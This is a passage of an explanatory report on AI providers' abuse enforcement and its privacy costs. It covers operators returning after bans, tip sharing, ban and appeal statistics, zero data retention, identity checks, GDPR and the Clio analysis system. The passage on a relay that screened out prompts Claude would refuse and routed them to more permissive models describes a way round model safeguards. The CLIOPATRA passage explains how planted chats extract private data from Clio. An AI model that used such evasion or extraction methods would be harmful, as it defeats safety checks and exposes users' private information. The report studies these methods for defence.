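A provider can sometimes ban the accounts it knows about and keep investigating from its records. After banning accounts linked to Chinese police and state security, Anthropic continued to map their wider networks. One lead was a commercial VPN's exit server that appeared in two of the three cases, which is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic also banned a second cluster of accounts belonging to a Chinese media-monitoring operation and kept tracing the infrastructure they shared. Zero data retention makes such investigations harder because they depend on records.

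### What operators did after a ban

The relay that served the virologists regained access to Claude within days of the May bans. Within weeks, its operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The scientists who used the relay could still reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

The operator's return also gave Anthropic new evidence. The relay now sent biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models, and its developer had a test that checked that prompts Claude would reject never reached Claude. The chikungunya work had advanced, and Anthropic concluded that it involved more than a funding proposal. Investigators might have learned some of this by delaying the bans, but they could not have seen all of it in May because the relay changed partly in response to Claude's refusals.

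After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July 2026. It doesn't give separate totals for before and after the ban, so it is unclear how much the ban reduced the copying.

According to OpenAI, scam centres also often return and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. After WhatsApp banned fake investment groups run by one Cambodian operation, the scammers drafted messages to explain their disappearance to their targets, claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. Victims are even less likely to realise from an AI provider's ban that they are being scammed, because they probably don't know that the scammer has lost access to a model.

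OpenAI has caught a Russian influence operation called "Stop News" twice. The operators had generated a lot of images before OpenAI exposed them in October 2024. When they returned, they mostly asked for text, including scripts for news videos, but they still published on websites posing as the same African and British news outlets. They could easily change their prompts, but giving up the websites would have meant building new ones. OpenAI's June 2025 report lists another returning influence operation, STORM-2035.

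These cases don't show how often operators return. A provider can report a return only if it recognises the operator, so it misses those who changed enough to look new. It also wouldn't normally publish a report about an operator who gave up.

### Tips from outside

A banned operator can also turn up on another company's service. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan user who ordered tweets in batches of 50.

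Tips help because they raise the base rate. Suppose 20 of 100 accounts named in a partner's tips are abusive. The test from the opening example would flag, on average, 18 of the abusive accounts and 0.8 of the 80 innocent ones. Its precision would be about 96 percent instead of 8 percent, although the test is no better.

Outsiders may also know things that a provider can't learn from prompts. Anthropic found the Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic through a tip from INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Most of the material looked like a local journalist's work, but the project had reported that Wagner founded and funded the radio station that broadcast it. The project's research also independently confirmed who was involved.

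Even a published report can help another company link its own cases to those in the report. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". When Anthropic exposed an operation the following year, OpenAI could tell from the details that the same actor was behind both.

A tip is weaker evidence if it rests on information that the second company already has. For example, one company might ban an account because of its internet address and send that address to another company, which has already flagged an account for using it. The second company might count the tip as a second signal, even though both suspicions rest on the same address. If each company treated the other's suspicion as confirmation, they could reinforce a mistake and ban an innocent person from both services. The second company has to find its own evidence, as Anthropic did in Kenya.

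Sharing is especially useful when each company sees only a harmless part of the work. In the dating studio's case, Anthropic told the other AI companies what their models were contributing. It also gave Apple and Google details that it had left out of its public report on the apps. Publishing everything would help more defenders, but the operators would also learn which traces to remove.

### Measuring success

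Tips and faster bans achieve little if operators carry on with new accounts. Ban counts don't show whether this is happening, because an operator who loses an account every day and replaces it within hours adds 30 bans a month to the total.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The company also publishes how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned.

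| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The jump in 2026 could mean more abuse, better detection, more replacement accounts or more mistakes. Anthropic also doesn't say how many bans were for fraud and how many were for using Claude from an unsupported country. Its stated grounds for enforcement have also widened. In its updates for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the following six months (Anthropic, 2025), it lists only violations of the Usage Policy. Starting with the next update (Anthropic, 2026), it also lists violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported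 regions.

The share of successful appeals tripled in the latest period. That is a reason for concern, but it isn't an error rate, because only about 3.5 percent of banned users appealed. Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes if everyone who didn't appeal deserved their ban, and about 1.2 million if those users were wrongly banned at the same rate as the users who appealed. The published figures don't show which estimate is closer, and reviewers may have decided some appeals wrongly.

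OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the numbers of government requests and child-safety reports, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. It links to separate reports required by EU law. According to the European Commission, such reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation.

OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on this subject, but it gives no error rate for account bans. It describes staff training and says that a new moderation model scored 42 percent better on an internal test, but that score doesn't show how many customers OpenAI banned by mistake. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no error rate either, and the data on complaints is in accompanying spreadsheets. The letter also says that OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions overstates how many users lost access.

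Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) similarly puts its detailed figures in separate files, and its overview gives no error rate. The report covers only certain features of the Claude app, so it would include little about a scam that ran through the API. Neither company's main transparency page gives the precision, recall or false positive rate of its bans.

Figures from social platforms show why appeals are a poor substitute. Agence Europe reports that platforms overturned 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users contested over two years. These decisions include post removals as well as account suspensions. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated reversal rates of 9.6 percent for YouTube and 46.2 percent for TikTok for the second half of 2025. YouTube's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing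 to admit them.

Independent review could help, but reviewers need the evidence. The Appeals Centre, which settles disputes between users and platforms, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in most cases about suspended accounts, platforms don't provide the content it needs to review their decisions. The problem would be worse for an AI provider, whose evidence may consist of private conversations from many linked accounts.

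A provider could estimate precision by having investigators examine a random sample of its bans without telling them what the detector had concluded. To estimate recall, investigators would also have to search the accounts that the detector didn't flag. In the opening example, only 100 of those 989,110 accounts are abusive, so investigators would have to examine nearly 10,000 random accounts, on average, to find one, and they might not recognise it as abusive.

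Outside tips give the provider an easier way to check its recall for operations. If partners reported 50 operations and the provider had found 30 of them before the tips arrived, its estimated recall would be about 60 percent. That estimate would probably be too high, since careless operators are easier for everybody to find.

To judge the effect of bans, a provider could measure how long known operators stay away and how much abuse they manage before it catches them again. It could also track the price of new accounts, which should rise if bans make working accounts scarce. Victims' losses matter most, but an AI provider seldom sees them. In the Date Bait case, when OpenAI banned the scammers, it lost its main source of information, their prompts.

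Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (material confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. Anthropic put the Kenyan campaign in Category One and the Central African one, which reached listeners by radio, in Category Four. A low category doesn't prove that a ban worked, because many influence campaigns fail to attract an audience even when nobody stops them. Ratings can also change with new evidence. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three, partly because British websites appeared to be its partners, and revised the rating after other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

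## What monitoring costs users in privacy

A provider that looks for hybrid operations has to search records that belong mostly to innocent people. In one search, Anthropic went through 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but Anthropic had to look at them all to find the few with possible harmful uses.

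How much privacy users lose depends on what the provider looks at. The table lists the main kinds of data, how each is used in detection, and whom each exposes.

| Data | What it helps a provider find | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs of one session | Openly harmful requests | The user and anyone the text mentions |
| History across sessions | Projects split into harmless-looking parts | The same people, over weeks or months |
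| Device and network traces | Linked accounts, false locations | Families, colleagues and strangers who share a connection |
| Payment details | Account pools, stolen cards | Cardholders, including victims of card theft |
| Identity documents | Resale, use from unsupported countries | Everyone who has to take the check |

Conversations often include information about people who never agreed to the provider's terms. For example, an employee at an insurance company might paste in a customer's letter about a back operation and ask for a polite reply. The customer's name and medical history would then be in the provider's records. The employee is exposed as well, because some monitoring systems send their warnings to the employer.

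Scam victims have even less say over monitoring. When Anthropic sampled the Chinese dating studio's exchanges, it read what victims had disclosed about illness and distress to someone they thought was a possible partner. This helped Anthropic understand the fraud, but it also meant that a second company saw messages the victims had intended for one person.

### Users who didn't know they were using Claude

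Relays expose the conversations of people who have never heard of the provider. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did the same with some of its users' requests. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, but later replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data.

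These requests contained names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords. Xiaomi's traffic alone included sensitive data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had come through model-routing services, which let a customer reach several companies' models through one connection and are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic has no indication that the traffic included data from people in the United States.

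Anthropic's investigators then described some of these users in a public report. One, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had used footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to ask Kimi whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Another, an engineer, revealed internal code while building a system for a state-owned company. A third worked with data from a Russian government agency and exposed the login details of a government database. Anthropic named none of them, but their employers might recognise the projects.

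The person on the cameras had the least choice. They were under surveillance without having an account, and information about their movements passed from the user to Moonshot, then to Anthropic, and in outline to the public.

Without stored requests, Anthropic probably couldn't have discovered that Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing on their customers' data. The public has good reason to want to know that, but the report seems to include more detail about individual customers than it needed. The number of people affected and the types of data would have supported the same accusation. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about this. Anthropic could try to notify them itself, but it would first have to search their conversations for contact details.

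### The dispute over zero data retention

Until June 2026, businesses that had negotiated zero data retention with Anthropic could use it with the company's most capable models. Anthropic then introduced a rule requiring 30-day data storage for those models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the rule overrode existing agreements and allowed no opt-out. In a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic predicted that the change would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

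Anthropic explains why it can't judge each request separately with the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Each variation might look like a clumsy question, and a system that keeps no record of requests can't count the attempts.

In the most striking case, the virologists' relay hid the content of their requests by sending them through a service with zero data retention. From this and four other biology cases, Anthropic concludes that safe access to such capabilities requires information about accounts and institutions, as well as some data retention.

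The case supports part of that conclusion. Zero retention made enforcement harder because it helped the scientists keep their access after the bans. But a classifier had blocked the original grant application without needing a 30-day history. The relay's developers also used Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention service and left evidence there of what they were building. Anthropic's investigators therefore learned a lot about this relay despite the hidden content, though a more careful developer might have left no evidence.

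The first argument for zero retention is confidentiality. Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers, many of whom said they couldn't easily use a model whose provider stored their data. Some handle privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see these. A bank that lets another company hold its data may also have to inform its customers and rewrite its contracts.

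Stored data can also leak. Under a 30-day retention rule, a firm that sends 10,000 requests a day has 300,000 in storage at any time, and a thief could take them all in one break-in. Strict access rules reduce this risk but can't remove it, whereas zero retention would leave no archive to steal.

Courts and governments can demand any data a company has kept. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists conversation content among the things authorities may request. A court order can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

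Both sides have good arguments, and the two companies' positions have moved closer because each is introducing a monitoring system that lets customers hold the data. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the category and severity of a suspected violation but not the text.

If the customer is a scam company, this arrangement has an advantage over Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which send the warnings to the customer. OpenAI would at least learn that something was wrong and could close the account. But it would have to decide based on little more than a label, and an innocent customer who wanted to appeal might have to hand over the documents the arrangement was meant to protect.

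An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's system, sees the dispute as being about who keeps the evidence. Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He adds that zero retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer. A large bank can do that work because it already employs security staff, but a company with four employees probably can't.

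Both companies limit zero retention. Until its new system is ready, Anthropic is offering it to eligible customers who use its Fable models for their own internal business. OpenAI may withdraw it from particular customers for particular models. If OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. It must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which protects honest customers but also warns dishonest ones.

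The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Go and Pro). Someone who asks about a breast lump on a personal account therefore gets less privacy protection than a bank's marketing department working under a zero-retention agreement.

### How long the records last

Retention periods vary with the type of account and, above all, with whether a safety system has flagged the conversation.

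| Provider and data | Normal retention |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer chats if the user refuses training | Up to 30 days in back-end storage |
| Anthropic, consumer chats if the user allows training | Up to five years |
| Anthropic, chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic, business use of its most capable models | At least 30 days, with temporary exceptions |
| Anthropic, flagged prompts and outputs | Up to two years |
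| Anthropic, safety scores of flagged chats | Up to seven years |
| OpenAI, logs for monitoring abuse of the API | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, API content under zero data retention | Not kept, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse |

The two-year and seven-year limits apply to both Anthropic's consumer and commercial products. A mistaken flag therefore reduces a user's privacy even if it never leads to a ban, because the provider may keep the conversation for two years instead of the usual 30 days. It can then keep the score for another five years after deleting the text. If a user challenged the score in the fourth year, nobody could check it against the original conversation.

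Some of these mistakes are predictable. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found that the company's classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because the personal details in a CV resemble the start of an attempt to track someone. A job applicant's address could be stored for two years as a result.

A promise of zero data retention doesn't automatically cover a customer's whole account, so a business has to check each feature it uses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes certain features, such as code execution, and lets the company keep usage statistics from its coding agent if the customer has turned on that kind of logging. Several of OpenAI's API features store conversations or files until the customer deletes them.

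### Identity checks

Anthropic may require an identity check when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. The check collects far more sensitive data than a phone number, and it may also let the provider link everything else in the account to the user's identity. For example, a year of conversations about depression, previously tied only to an email address with no name in it, might then be connected to a passport.

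Identity documents are attractive to thieves, and a provider that hires another company to examine them creates a second place from which they can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The supplier had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages, so some of those users had submitted a document to correct a mistake about their age.

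Identity checks also exclude people. A refugee whose passport has expired, or a transgender woman whose documents show a former name, may have more trouble passing than a criminal with a well-prepared identity. Others could pass but would rather not be checked, such as a dissident who fears that a government will demand the records.

An operator can get past a document check by using stolen documents, paying somebody else to take it or buying an account that has already passed. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the new identities that the virologists' relay used after the bans had gone through such a check. The checks still raise the operator's costs, so they make most sense for accounts that already look suspicious. Checking everyone would impose the same loss of privacy on many more innocent people.

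### Wrongful bans and European law

A mistaken ban is an annoyance for an occasional user, but a freelance programmer or a small company might lose access to tools and saved work that they need to earn a living. Even an accurate detector can flag far more innocent accounts than abusive ones, as the false-alarm arithmetic shows, so the right to challenge a decision is very important.

Users can also lose privacy when they appeal a decision. Suppose a therapist uses a model to tidy up notes, and a classifier mistakes a patient's account of abuse for something the therapist intends to do. To explain the mistake, the therapist has to tell a stranger about the patient. When a provider bans an account because of its links to others, it can't fully explain the decision without revealing something about those other accounts, which may also belong to innocent people.

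The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives users some protection. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Scoring an individual's account for signs of fraud would normally fit that definition. The law doesn't forbid this, and it recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. But a provider that relies on that interest has to show that the processing is necessary and that the user's own interests don't outweigh it. The provider also can't keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so it would have to justify keeping a score for seven years.

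Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. In that case the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

Human review has to be more than a token step. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers who lost their work when Uber deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud, and found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. It is less certain whether losing access to an AI model is a similarly significant effect, and the answer would probably depend on how much the person relied on it.

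In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score from an outside company might count if an AI provider nearly always followed it. A provider should be concerned about this if its reviewers have thirty seconds for each case and almost never disagree with the software.

Users can ask for their data and for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. An operator could use that right to learn which signals led to an account being detected. Companies may protect trade secrets and other people's data, but they can't use this as a reason to explain nothing. For example, a provider could tell a user that the ban concerned resale and which period it covered, without publishing its thresholds.

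The GDPR protects the people who appear in conversations as well as the account holders. A company that obtains someone's data from another source normally has to inform that person, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider would have a strong case for this exception with most scam victims, since it may know them only by a first name. The case is weaker for relayed users whose email addresses are in the records.

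### Looking at less

A provider can intrude less on users' privacy by checking metadata first, such as the time, size and network address of each request, and reading the text only if the metadata look suspicious. Anthropic uses metadata to identify accounts that belong to relays. This approach would probably have missed much of the Bangladeshi fake-news operation, whose accounts stood out because of the content of their requests. Metadata can be intimate too, since a few weeks of access times may reveal when someone sleeps, travels or loses a job.

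Another option is to let software read everything but restrict what people can read. By default, Anthropic's staff can't open the conversations it keeps under the 30-day rule. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Some organisations can obtain their own access logs. These limits protect customers from curious employees but slow investigations, and reviewers can still read conversations that the software flags by mistake.

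Deleting conversations sooner limits the damage from leaks and legal demands, but it also helps operators who work slowly. If a team obtains one part of a harmful project every six weeks, a provider that keeps conversations for 30 days never holds two parts at once. The provider could delete the text and keep only a note that the account had obtained the first part. That would preserve the pattern, but if the note was wrong, neither the user nor a reviewer could prove it.

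### Clio and the limits of aggregate analysis

Analysts can answer some questions without reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of chats. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model describes each remaining group, and another removes any description that still contains private information. An analyst might see that many people want help with tax forms, but not who they are.

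The researchers measured how much private information remained by having a model rate the text at each stage from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10 percent of 5,000 raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which the researchers treated as private. After the first summary, the share fell to about 1.5 percent. None of the group descriptions scored below 4.

The result is encouraging but doesn't rule out leaks. Finding no leaks in 100 descriptions, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The rating model was 98 percent accurate on 1,237 test examples, but the private details in those examples were invented and inserted, and real ones may be harder to spot.

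When Anthropic uses Clio to catch abuse, it switches off two of the protections, the minimum group size and the final check for private information, so the figures don't describe this use. Authorised staff can also trace the results back to individual accounts, which is necessary to ban anyone. In this mode, Clio found a network of accounts all producing search-engine keywords on one topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on such groups alone, because they could include innocent users.

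The summaries can introduce errors. People who checked 100 randomly chosen summaries judged 93 percent of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A novelist who spent an hour on dialogue and five minutes asking about poison might therefore appear interested only in poison.

The researchers also estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for about $49. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours. At that price, expense no longer limits how many private conversations a company can examine, which leaves only its own rules and the law as limits.

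In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract private information from such a system. They ran their own copy of Clio on real chats from a public collection, plus medical conversations they had invented. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the group's description reveal the target's illness. In the most favourable setting, the attack worked for 65 percent of the targets, and the illnesses it extracted were almost always correct. With 100,000 chats in the system, it worked on fewer targets but was just as precise.

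The attack gets around the minimum group size because the attacker supplies the rest of the group. Clio also requires several different accounts in each group, but a pool of accounts would meet that requirement. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described possible improvements, but questioned how practical the attack would be. The attacker would have to plant a very large number of chats and also see the results. Seeing the results has become easier now that Anthropic has let three outside research institutions run studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, and has published aggregate data from them. Its additional privacy audit did not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who planted conversations before a study. They want mathematical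 guarantees that limit how much any one conversation can affect the output. Such guarantees are difficult to apply to written descriptions and would make the results less detailed.

Even a perfectly private version of Clio would miss some of what investigators need. It finds what many conversations have in common and drops small groups of conversations, so it would miss a single user planning serious harm.

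### Proving that you are one person

Identity checks give a provider more information than it needs to stop account pools. The provider needs to know that a thousand accounts belong to a thousand different people, but it doesn't need their names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for users to prove that they are different people without revealing their names.

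An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential. When the person opens an account, their device proves cryptographically that they hold a valid credential, without showing which one. The provider sees the same pseudonym whenever the person returns. Another service sees a different pseudonym, so the two can't match their records, and the issuer can't tell where the person has used the credential.

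If a provider allowed one account per credential, a pool of 1,000 accounts would require 1,000 people's credentials instead of $260 worth of phone codes. Bans would also last, because a banned person who returned would have the same pseudonym. The provider would not learn the person's name or date of birth.

The pseudonyms that protect users would also prevent companies from warning one another about a particular person. A scam compound with 300 workers could use 300 genuine credentials, and its managers could take them from trafficked workers as easily as they take passports. The credential also can't show anything about software that sends requests through an API after a real person has opened the account.

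A mistaken ban also does more harm when it is lasting. Today, a user whose appeal fails can often open another account with a new email address. If each person had only one credential, that user could not return, so the provider would need a much better appeals process than it does with disposable accounts.
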